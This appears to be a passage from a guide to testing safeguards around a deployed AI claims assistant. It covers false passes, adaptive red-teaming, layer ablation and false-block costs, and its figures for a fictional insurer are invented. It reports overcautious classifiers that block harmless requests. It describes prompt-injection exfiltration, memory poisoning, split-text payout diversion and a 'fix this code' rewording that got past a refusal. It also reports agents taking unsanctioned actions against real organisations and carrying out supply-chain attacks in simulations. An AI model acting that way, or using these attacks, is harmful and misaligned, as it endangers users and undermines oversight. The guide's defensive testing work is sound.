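A restriction usually forbids a particular action, but the deployer wants to prevent an effect. If the test checks only whether the action is blocked, the restriction can pass even though the effect still occurs.

In earlier attacks on ChatGPT, hidden instructions had made it add a user's private data to a web link and open the link, which sent the data to the attacker. OpenAI responded with a rule that ChatGPT could open links only exactly as supplied. On 26 September 2025 the security company Radware reported that data could still leak while ChatGPT obeyed the rule, because an outsider could learn the data from which links ChatGPT opened. Radware's *ZombieAgent* dates OpenAI's fix to 16 December, 81 days after the report. A tester who only tried to make ChatGPT alter a link would have seen it refuse every time, and would have passed the safeguard.

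A second rule failed because it covered only one order of events. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, in any chat that had already used a connection to an outside service such as email. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the connection, so an attacker who got an instruction into the memory could have it run again in later chats. This account comes from Radware, which sells protection against such attacks, but Bugcrowd reproduced the reported leak before passing it to OpenAI.

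Under the insurer's restriction, only a handler can change payout details. This is meant to prevent payments to accounts that the customer has not approved. The insurer tests the restriction without the model. A script logs in with the assistant's permissions and calls the assistant's functions in every possible order on a test database. With eight functions, there are 4,680 sequences of up to four calls, and more if the script tries several values in each call. After every sequence, the script checks where a payment would go. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone can persuade the model to make those calls.

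Suppose the script shows that the assistant can open a second claim for the same customer, fill in all its fields, and merge it with the first. The rule blocks changes to the account on an existing claim but doesn't cover new claims, and the merged claim keeps the newer account, so the assistant can redirect the payment in three permitted steps. The deployer can fix this by checking the account when the payment is made, whichever function entered it.

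A script like this can miss effects that depend on people or on other systems. For example, the assistant may be allowed to update a customer's phone number, and a handler may later ring that number to confirm a new account. The insurer should find out who or what later uses each field the assistant can write to. Attack cases that run through the whole product then show whether the model uses these openings.

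Leaks need a different check because they leave the database unchanged. The insurer can prepare two claims that differ only in one secret, such as a medical note, and run the same attack document on both. It then compares everything that left the system: links opened, emails sent, searches made, and the order and timing of each. If these differ consistently between the two claims, an outsider could learn something about the secret, even if every action was within the rules. The model's behaviour varies even on the same claim, so the comparison needs many runs on each. ChatGPT's rule on links would have failed this test if the tester had included an attack that used the gap.

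If a restriction relies on a person's approval, the approval step needs to be tested. OpenAI describes a design in which the run stops before a sensitive action and resumes only when the application approves or rejects it. The insurer should check that nothing happens if the handler rejects the request or never answers, and that the system can't carry out a different action from the one the handler saw. In the demonstration on Google's Jules, the agent drew up a plan that included the attacker's instructions, and the product approved it automatically, without review by a person who might have caught the attack.

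The insurer judges all these tests by checking the records in the claims database and the payment system directly, just as it checked records when it reproduced the flaw.

The table lists the false pass that each wrapper is most likely to produce and the test that would expose it.

| Wrapper | Typical false pass | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule filter | The reported characters disappear, but others survive, form during deletion or arrive by another route | Generate many inputs, run the filter on its own output, and search every outgoing request for forbidden characters |
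| Classifier | It detects short attacks in a trial setup, but the live product only labels them, splits them up or continues when the classifier fails | Use the live settings, place attacks across the cuts in long files, and disconnect or delay the classifier |
| Added instruction | It works in a short prompt at the start of a conversation | Run the full production prompt with and without the line, late in a conversation and beside conflicting lines |
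| Restriction | The product refuses the forbidden action, but permitted actions produce the same effect | Run the permitted functions in every order, check the final effect, and compare outgoing actions when only a secret differs |

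## Red-teaming the wrapped system

So far the insurer has chosen every test input in advance. A dishonest repair shop would send a document, see whether the money arrived, and change the next document if it didn't. Adaptive red-teaming imitates this process on the whole product, with every wrapper switched on.

### What adaptive attacks add to a stored suite

A regression suite can show that old attacks still fail, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the people who wrote its cases had not seen how the finished wrapper reacts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that safeguards passing fixed tests, some with no failures, often fail against attacks that adapt to them.

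The claims assistant is exposed to such attackers because it reads documents that outsiders write. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same risk in Google's Gemini, where some tools read untrusted data and an instruction planted there can make the model mishandle the user's data or permissions. The paper explains how Google DeepMind tests Gemini models for this weakness.

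An attack developed for one setting can also work in others. Attacks developed on a simulated office raised the success rate in CAISI's hijacking tests from 11% to 81%. They also succeeded in simulated travel, messaging and banking products, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about a product to hijack it.

CAISI and its partners analysed the 2026 red-teaming competition and found that attacks developed on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. The insurer's testers should therefore start with attacks that have beaten well-defended models. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models in the competition. If the insurer rents one of those closed models and these attacks fail, that would be no evidence that its wrapper works.

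### Why results on the bare model do not carry over

Many published red-teaming figures describe models rather than finished products. In the competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 41 scenarios was a prepared conversation in which the attacker filled in one passage, such as part of an email or a comment in a program. The insurer can't use any of these figures as the failure rate of its claims assistant.

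An application can stop an attack that works on its model. One way to steal data is to make a model write a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the private data in the link's address. The application sends the data to the attacker when it tries to display the image. Google says that its Gemini application doesn't display external images, so this attack doesn't work even if the model writes the link. Google built that protection on purpose, but the insurer could have similar protection by accident if its text-extraction software drops invisible characters.

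An application can also create dangers that a test of the bare model would miss, because it can give the model tools to do things it could not do alone. CAISI gave its test agent command-line access to a computer, then tried to make it download and run a program from an untrusted address. In other new tests, it planted instructions to send out the user's files or to email phishing links to everyone the user was meeting. The agent often obeyed.

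A wrapper can leave an opening when the model is more capable than the filter that monitors it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that an attacker may be able to prompt the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Separate tests of the model and the monitor could miss this opening. In comments on draft US guidance, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked for red teams to work in realistic deployment environments.

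The insurer therefore gives its testers a full copy of the product, including the live upload page, text extraction, memory and tools, with invented claims in the database. Staff play the claims handlers, since a misleading summary does harm only if a handler acts on it.

### Planning the campaign

The insurer first writes down the harm the testers must try to cause. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers turn a policy into a safeguard requirement that states which attackers and assumptions it covers. The insurer's requirement is: "The safeguards must prevent anyone who can only supply documents and messages for a claim from directing the payout to an account that the customer has not approved." The testers may cause this harm in any way, including by misleading a handler.

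The insurer must also decide whether to count an attack that the assistant's summary reveals. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it, so the competition's success rates leave out many harmful attacks that the final answer revealed. The insurer counts every diverted payout as a success and separately records whether the summary would have alerted a handler.

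Next, the testers receive the list of input fields that the insurer drew up for its filter tests. They may combine these fields in one attack, for example by planting a note in one conversation and using it in a later one. The competition did not cover such attacks, because each attacker controlled only one passage and the agent had only one turn to respond.

The insurer then decides how much each group of testers knows about the safeguards. One group knows only what a customer or repair shop can see. Another knows that the product has a filter, a warning in the system prompt and a restriction on payout details, but not how they work. A third group has the filter's character list, the full system prompt and the restriction's rules, as a former employee might. If an attack works only for the third group, this suggests that the protection depends partly on secrecy, and the insurer should plan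 for these details leaking.

Testers' knowledge also includes feedback on their attempts. A real repair shop might wait weeks to learn whether an attack had worked, but the insurer shows testers the claim record after each attempt so that they don't waste paid hours. Participants in the competition also got quick feedback, saw the conversation up to the planted passage, and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. According to Dziemian and colleagues, real attackers usually know less, so the results are an upper bound for this kind of one-turn attack.

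Before the testers start, the insurer needs permission from the model's provider. The provider can't easily tell a tester from a criminal, and its terms may forbid attempts to get around safeguards. If the provider suspended the insurer's account, the live claims assistant could stop working. The insurer asks for written permission that names the account, the dates and the kinds of attack, and it uses a separate account for the tests. It also asks for permission from any other company whose systems the attacks will pass through. If the provider refuses, the insurer can still test its filter and its payout rules without calling the model.

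Testers can automate some of the attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But a capable AI agent may act outside the test. UK AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The insurer's copy of the product should have no connection to real bank accounts, email or the open internet, even if all the testers are meant to be human.

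### Budget, stopping and the log

The insurer bases its initial red-teaming budget on the attacker's likely gain. A diverted payout is worth £8,000, so a dishonest shop could hire a specialist at £400 a day for 20 days before spending more than it would gain from one claim. The insurer therefore budgets 20 days, or 160 hours. This is a minimum, because an attacker could reuse a successful document on many claims.

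The testers' skill matters as much as their hours. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results. Three of the insurer's own programmers might find nothing in 160 hours only because they had never done this work. UK AISI recommends that outside parties either gather the evidence or assess it. The insurer hires specialists and pays them a bonus for each success, so they have a reason to keep trying. Before they test the wrapped system, it asks them to attack the product with all the wrappers off. If they can't divert a payout without the wrappers, their failure against the wrapped system will be weak evidence that the wrappers work.

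The testers use the whole budget, even if an attack succeeds on the first day. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A report of five successful attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort behind it, because the same team might have found ten if it had worked twice as long.

The log has to include failed and abandoned attempts. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. For each attempt, the insurer records the tester, the time spent, the route, the product version, what the tester could see and what happened to the payout.

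The success rate per attempt can also be low even when many attackers get through. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,000 attacks from an online game in which players tried to make a model reveal a password. They labelled an attack successful if the player got the password, because a judge that looks for bad intentions can miss a subtle attack that works. They recommend the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed in a session of several attempts. If 100 attackers make 5,000 attempts and 20 of the attackers succeed once each, only 0.4% of attempts succeed, but the attacker failure rate is just 80%. The insurer has decided to accept a 5% chance of success for each dishonest shop, so it needs an attacker failure rate of at least 95%.

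The insurer's rule about suspicious uploads makes this measurement difficult, because testers who are locked out after five attempts learn very little. For account bans, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The main red team keeps its access, but the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. If the insurer finds that registering as a new repair shop takes ten hours, a tester who succeeds after 30 hours of work and four simulated lockouts is recorded as having spent 70 hours.

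The insurer's first campaign gives these invented results, before any time for lockouts:

| What the testers knew | Hours spent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What a customer or repair shop can see | 60 | 0 |
| That the three wrappers exist | 50 | 0 |
| The character list, system prompt and payout rules | 50 | 2 |

Both successes used visible text split between an invoice and a message. The filter had nothing to remove, and the assistant combined the two parts and told the handler in its summary that the customer had confirmed a new account. Nobody had checked whether the summary's claims about payment matched the claim record.

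The insurer tries each successful attack on other test claims to see how widely it works. It then removes any parts the attack doesn't need, writes variants, and adds the shortened attack and its variants to the regression suite. The repair is a rule in the insurer's software that holds back any summary mentioning a payout account that is not already in the record.

### Which layer stopped the attack

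When an attack fails against a product with several wrappers, the insurer needs to know which of them stopped it. Otherwise, an engineer might later remove the one that mattered. The obvious method is to switch off one wrapper at a time and repeat the attack. For the version of the product in the first campaign, the insurer takes 40 of the testers' attacks and runs each one five times in every combination of its three wrappers. It counts a run as a failure if the payout account changes or the summary advises the handler to change it. The results are invented:

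| Wrappers switched on | Failures in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 130 |
| Filter | 22 |
| Warning | 104 |
| Restriction | 31 |
| Warning and restriction | 24 |
| Filter and restriction | 4 |
| Filter and warning | 15 |
| All three | 3 |

Removing the filter from the full product raises the failures from 3 to 24, and removing the restriction raises them to 15. Removing the warning raises them only to 4, which could be chance. The warning seems to help when it is the only wrapper, but it adds little alongside the other two. If it also makes the assistant less useful, the insurer has a reason to drop it.

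Switching wrappers off one at a time can mislead when two of them do the same job. If the insurer had two filters that removed the same characters, it could switch off either one without any new failures, and might conclude that it needed neither. Testing each wrapper alone would reveal the overlap. The 40 attacks should also include some written against each version, because testers attacking the full product target whatever it leaves open, while an attacker facing only the restriction would try something else.

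NVIDIA publishes a test of this kind for NeMo Guardrails, its free software for adding safeguards to chatbots. *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* describes how NVIDIA ran Garak, a tool with a large collection of known attacks, against a sample chatbot with no protection. NVIDIA then added general instructions, rules that keep the conversation on permitted topics, and a check in which a model reviews the inputs and outputs. In the malware-generation category, the share of attacks blocked rose from 50.2% with no protection to 92.2%, 93.7% and 100% as each safeguard was added.

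Adding layers sometimes reduced protection. In a category named after the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, protection rose from 27.3% to 61.3% with the first two layers, then fell to 52.7% when NVIDIA added the review. In another category, the general instructions alone cut protection from 92.8% to 69.5%. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an old model, so the figures don't indicate how well a current product would do. NVIDIA also added the layers in only one order, so the results can't show what the review would achieve without the others.

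*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested defences separately and together. Maiorano built small programs that imitate a chatbot's replies and scanned them for weaknesses. The unprotected version produced 40 findings, each of them evidence that an attack had worked. A filter for known attack phrases reduced this to 25, a set of usage limits to 6, and all the defences together to none.

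The usage limits were less effective than they looked. The version with only these limits produced no jailbreak findings, although nothing in it recognised jailbreaks. It accepted at most five requests a second from one address, which cut off some of the scanner's attacks before they finished. A patient attacker would have sent the requests more slowly. The insurer should record why each attack ended and repeat any that hit a limit, with longer pauses between requests.

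Maiorano also had a model reword the attacks. The phrase filter then blocked 15 percentage points fewer of the jailbreaks and 25 points fewer of the attempts to extract the system prompt. The programs only imitate a chatbot, so the test can't show how many reworded attacks would have worked on a real model. In a further test, he put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, and the block rates were the same as for the filter alone. He would have had to test Gemini without the filter to find out how much the model's own refusals contribute.

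### When there is no attacker

Some flaws appear without anyone trying to trigger them, such as a model sometimes swapping the day and month in a date. To test for these, testers play ordinary customers rather than attackers. A language model can also play the customer, given documents to upload and a goal such as reporting a burst pipe. The simulated customer should sometimes leave out a document, correct itself or ask an unrelated question, since a flaw may appear only after several messages.

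Pfister and colleagues distinguish ordinary users from attackers in their tests, and treat each visit as a session of several requests. They use these sessions to measure how much a defence hinders users, but a deployer can also use them to look for the flaw. Pfister and colleagues stress that the simulated users must resemble the particular product's users. A model playing a customer may write more clearly and upload neater documents than real people do, so the insurer should compare the simulated sessions with real ones.

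The more direct method is to sample real traffic, replace the personal details and run the documents through the wrapped system. A purely random sample may contain too few examples of the documents that cause most of the trouble. Suppose 2% of the documents are handwritten, and the assistant gets the date wrong in 3% of those but in only 0.05% of typed ones. The insurer tests 1,000 handwritten and 2,000 typed documents and finds 31 errors. The plain average of about 1% is far too high, because a third of the sample was handwritten. Weighted by their real share of the traffic, the rates give:

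0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.05% = about 0.11%

At 20,000 documents a month, that is about 22 wrong dates, more than half of them from handwritten documents. The insurer could send the handwritten documents to a person.

Some types of document need more runs than others. UK AISI offers a free tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough. This prevents testers from continuing until they like the result, provided the insurer sets the required precision beforehand.

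Simulations can also reveal harm that no user asked for. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. A deployer whose product can take actions should therefore check everything the assistant did in a simulated session, even if it completed the customer's task.

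### What an unsuccessful campaign is worth

After adding its new rule on summaries, the insurer runs a second campaign. This time all the testers have the full text of the wrappers, and none succeeds in 160 hours. A sceptic could object that red-teaming never proves a system safe, and UK AISI's record supports this. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI says it has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it has tested.

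However, the same report shows how much the effort needed to break safeguards can differ. UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours for the second. Both would have failed a pass-or-fail test, although the second would probably have deterred many more people.

For each tester, Clymer and colleagues plot the hours spent against the number of harmful requests that the tester got the system to fulfil. They compare this curve with an estimate of how long real attackers would be willing to keep trying. The insurer could instead plot the number of test claims on which a tester diverted the payout. Their proposal is a worked example for a hypothetical developer. It assumes that the testers are at least as able, well equipped and motivated as the attackers, and that the safeguards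 in the test are no stronger than those in the live product.

If testers find no successful attacks, the curve is flat and the insurer can only calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If testers find successful attacks at a steady average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/T. After 160 hours without a success, the true rate could therefore be as high as one success every 53 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker who works for 20 hours has a 31% chance of success. To bring this chance down to 5%, the insurer would need almost 1,170 hours of testing without a success, or about 58 times as long as the attacker works.

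The steady rate is an assumption. The competition's results fit it fairly well, but they come from hundreds of people attacking many scenarios. A small team may use up its best ideas in the first week, after which more hours from the same people would add little. New testers with different experience would be more informative.

Few deployers can pay for a thousand hours of expert attacks. The insurer can protect its customers better by making a successful attack harder to repeat or less harmful, for example by requiring customers to log in and confirm any new account. The red team can then look for ways around the confirmation step.

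There is also no accepted scale for the result. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across deployments. Until a standard exists, the insurer should report how many hours the testers spent, what they knew, which routes they tried and which version they attacked.

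The evidence also loses value over time. UK AISI needed 10 minutes for the first system because a suitable weakness was already public, while the second required a new attack. If someone published that attack, the next person might need only minutes. In its principles, UK AISI asks developers to plan regular reassessments and to judge that plan together with the test results before deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. When a new way around filters like the insurer's becomes public, the insurer should have its testers try it before relying on the 160 hours again.

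## Deciding whether the wrapper is good enough

Pfister and colleagues point out that blocking all inputs gives maximum security but makes the product unusable. A filter that did this would have passed every attack test so far, so the insurer also has to measure how its wrappers affect honest customers and decide how much disruption it will accept in return for protection.

### Counting false blocks

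A false block is any legitimate request that the wrapper refuses, alters or degrades, so counting refusals isn't enough. The insurer runs its 200 benign near-neighbour documents through the product with all the wrappers off, then with one wrapper on at a time. A claims handler compares the results without knowing which version produced them. A document counts against a wrapper only if the product handled it correctly without that wrapper.

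The character filter alters some of these documents. Turning a Scottish flag emoji into a black flag hardly matters in a message about a burst pipe. Removing the zero-width character from a Persian name matters more, because the name on an invoice may no longer match the customer's record.

The insurer can fix the flags by allowing the invisible characters only where they complete the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. Those three sequences are fixed, so an attacker can't hide a sentence in them. The Persian character is harder to allow because an attacker's zero-width code might use it too. The filter could keep the character when it appears alone between two Persian letters and delete longer runs, but the insurer would have to rerun its attack cases to see what that lets through.

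Near-neighbours are deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often customers will have trouble. Pfister and colleagues tested their defences on 1,000 ordinary requests and on 60 that they had written to look suspicious, and most defences did very differently on the two sets. The insurer therefore also runs 3,000 recent documents from real traffic. A handler reads everything the wrappers stop, because a real sample may contain a real attack. The invented results, from before any repair to the filter, are:

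| Wrapper | Near-neighbours affected, of 200 | Real documents affected, of 3,000 | Most common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 34 | 6 | A flag turns black or a Persian name fails to match |
| Warning | 11 | 24 | The summary omits a request that the customer really made |
| Restriction | 46 | 39 | A genuine change of bank waits for a handler |

The warning looks the least harmful on the near-neighbours, but it affects four times as many real documents as the filter. The insurer chose most of the near-neighbours for their unusual characters, whereas the warning goes wrong on ordinary letters that contain customer requests.

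Counting refusals would not have revealed this damage. Pfister and colleagues found that a protective system prompt can shorten a model's answers and change their content even when the model refuses nothing. Length is only a rough sign of quality because a shorter summary may be better, so the insurer relies on the handler's comparison.

The rate per request can also understate the effect on customers. Pfister and colleagues use the session completion rate, the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. If a claim takes 12 requests and the wrapper wrongly blocks 1% of requests, each independently of the others, about 11% of honest customers will be blocked at least once.

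A low average block rate can hide users whom a safeguard blocks constantly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that, when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it said the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling who reported a block on the first turn of nearly every session, including one where he typed only "hello!". A tester with a different account might never have seen this. The insurer should break down its results by language, document type and repair shop.

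Customers can report a false block only if they know about it. Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered work on developing advanced language models. It later made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The insurer should tell customers when it holds a document and give them a way to object.

### Why most blocks can be false

The classifier that the insurer is considering for visible instructions could also block far more legitimate requests than attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, and that the classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. It would block 99 attacks and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests would be an attack.

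On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would block 990 attacks and 10 harmless requests, so 99% of its blocks would be correct. The insurer therefore has to recalculate this percentage using the share of attacks it expects in real traffic. In the larger example, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,000 for even half of its blocks to be correct.

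Whether 9,999 false blocks are too many depends on what happens to a blocked request. If a handler spends three minutes on each of the 10,098 blocked requests, the work takes about 505 hours and costs about £15,000 at £30 an hour. At £8,000 per diverted payout, the 99 attacks could have cost up to £792,000. But if the restriction on payout details would have stopped 95 of them anyway, the classifier prevents only four losses, totalling £32,000.

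Handlers who see about 100 false alarms for every attack may also start approving documents without reading them. The insurer can check this by putting a few harmless test attacks in the review queue and counting how many the handlers catch.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate documents. The table compares the setting above with a more lenient one, again for 1,000,000 requests with 100 attacks. Each missed attack costs £8,000. A false block costs £1.50 if a handler quickly releases the document, or £20 if the customer has to phone.

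| Setting | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Total cost at £1.50 per false block | Total cost at £20 per false block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 9,999 | £23,000 | £208,000 |
| Lenient | 5 | 1,000 | £41,500 | £60,000 |

The strict setting is better if handlers can clear false blocks quickly. If customers have to phone about them, the lenient setting is better, so it may be worth improving the review process before adjusting the classifier.

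Pfister and colleagues combine security and usability in one score:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q measures security, for example by the attacker failure rate, and R measures usability, for example by the session completion rate. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much usability counts.

Suppose that under the strict setting, 97% of attackers fail and 90% of honest sessions finish without a block. Under the lenient setting, the figures are 93% and 98%. If the score gives honest sessions a weight λ of 0.5 and attackers' failures the remaining weight, the strict setting scores 0.935 and the lenient one 0.955. If λ is 0.2, the strict setting scores 0.956 and the lenient one 0.940. The strict setting scores higher whenever λ is below one third.

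The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but it can give a useless wrapper the highest score. A wrapper that blocks everything has a Q of 1 and an R of 0, so it scores 0.98 when λ is 0.02, which is higher than either setting. The insurer should therefore set minimum values for Q and R before comparing scores. It needs at least 95% of attackers to fail, which rules out the lenient setting regardless of λ.

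The same trade-off arises when the insurer combines wrappers. Pfister and colleagues resubmitted attacks from their game to three defences, and only 14.5% were blocked by all three. Blocking whenever any defence raises a flag would therefore stop many more attacks than blocking only when all three do, but it also combines their false blocks. For some values of λ, the best rule was in between, such as requiring two flags.

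They also tried locking a session after several blocks. A limit of three blocks stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past the individual defences, but made the service somewhat worse for legitimate users. The insurer plans to send a shop's documents to a human reviewer after five suspicious uploads. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of documents, an honest shop that uploads 200 a month will reach five flags in about two and a half months. The insurer should let old flags expire, or large honest shops will all end up under review.

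### How Anthropic patched Fable 5

Anthropic had to make this decision about its own model in June 2026. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. Anthropic responded to a reported bypass by adding a classifier, as a deployer might, even though it can change its models' weights.

Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes a description by Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones, and asked it to review the code for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to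 exploit a vulnerability.

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* confirms that Amazon's red team worked with Anthropic on the protections. Amazon's involvement is valuable because it knew exactly what it had reported, but it also sells access to Fable 5.

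Anthropic didn't publish the number of runs behind the 99% figure. One failure in 200 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 2.8%, while 50 failures in 10,000 would be consistent with a rate of at most about 0.7%. Anthropic also didn't specify whether the cases included rewordings or other variants, so the figure is evidence only about the reported technique.

The false-block rate is missing too. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often. A later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards by Anthropic helps explain why. It divides requests into four categories:

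- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk work that attackers and defenders both do, such as developing exploits, which they should also block for now.
- Low-risk work of the same kind, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
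- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing simple or known vulnerabilities, which the classifiers are not meant to block.

The request "fix this code" looks like it belongs in the benign category, so a classifier that blocks the bypass has to distinguish it from everyday programming. The insurer could write a similar list for its own filter to separate the legitimate documents it has chosen to hold from those the filter stops by mistake.

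Anthropic later reported improvements without giving the starting point. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports 60% fewer false positives for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company rewrote the rules for another classifier, consulted experts and retrained it. Biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but gives no miss rate.

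The clearest published measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance comes from running the same model with and without them. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) compares Anthropic's scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that doesn't test cybersecurity, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% without the safeguards and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with them. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the runs were independent, the gap alone would fall just short of statistical significance.

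Testing also needs to cover what happens after a block. Fable 5.1 passes some blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of simulated attacks that paddo describes, every successful attack came from a response by Opus 4.8, and none came from Fable 5.1's 2,826 direct answers. If the insurer sends blocked documents to a simpler assistant, it has to run test attacks on that assistant too.

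### How serious was the bypass?

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports the government's position that the bypass could give Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), an unnamed official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* calls the bypass narrow and says the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

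According to Fortune (2026), Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* describes her as the only outside expert to have read it. She considered the work ordinary defence and denied that there had been a jailbreak. She also joined more than 100 security specialists in asking the government to withdraw the controls. After Fable 5 returned, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

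Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this output gave attackers little. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, because the test code contained known or planted flaws. The same prompt might reveal something new in unfamiliar code, where Fable 5 could have a larger advantage over other models. Anthropic stated that testers had found no universal jailbreak. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, cites the model's own documentation as reporting that UK AISI had a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days.

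In its later post, Anthropic proposes a draft severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The scale adds up scores for how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would probably receive that score. CNAS proposes similar criteria but also considers whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended work.

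The insurer can ask the same question about its own flaw. A dishonest repair shop can already send a forged letter asking for payment to a new account. Hidden text would let the shop change the account without anyone seeing the request, so the insurer should treat the flaw as serious even though the fraud is old.

### Release, tighten or switch off

Before testing, the insurer decided that each dishonest shop could have at most a 5% chance of success and that the wrappers could affect at most 2% of real documents. The filter and restriction affected 45 of the 3,000 sampled documents, or 1.5%. Adding the warning raised this to 69, or 2.3%. The warning also did little to stop attacks when the other wrappers were on, so the insurer dropped it.

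The evidence on attacks doesn't meet the other limit, because even after the second red-teaming campaign, a skilled attacker who works for 20 hours could have up to a 31% chance of success. The insurer can't release the product as it stands.

Tightening the character filter would not help much, because both successful attacks in the first campaign used visible text. A stricter classifier might catch such text but would also block more legitimate messages. The insurer could instead require customers to confirm any new bank account. This would inconvenience only customers who really change banks, and the insurer can test most of it in ordinary software.

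As soon as the insurer confirms the flaw, it should switch off the assistant's access to claim records, keep the summaries, and restore access once it has approved a wrapper. If no safeguard is good enough, access can stay off. A narrow switch like this has to exist before an emergency. Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreign nationals, so all its customers lost both models.

Switching to another model makes sense only if that model lacks the flaw or the flaw causes less harm in it. The insurer would also have to repeat its tests, since the new model may have other flaws and may respond differently to the same wrappers.

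The insurer chooses the filter, the restriction, the rule on summaries and the new confirmation step. The product has changed since the red team attacked it, so the insurer reruns the regression suite and gives the testers another 24 hours to look for ways around the confirmation step.

### Trying a wrapper on live traffic

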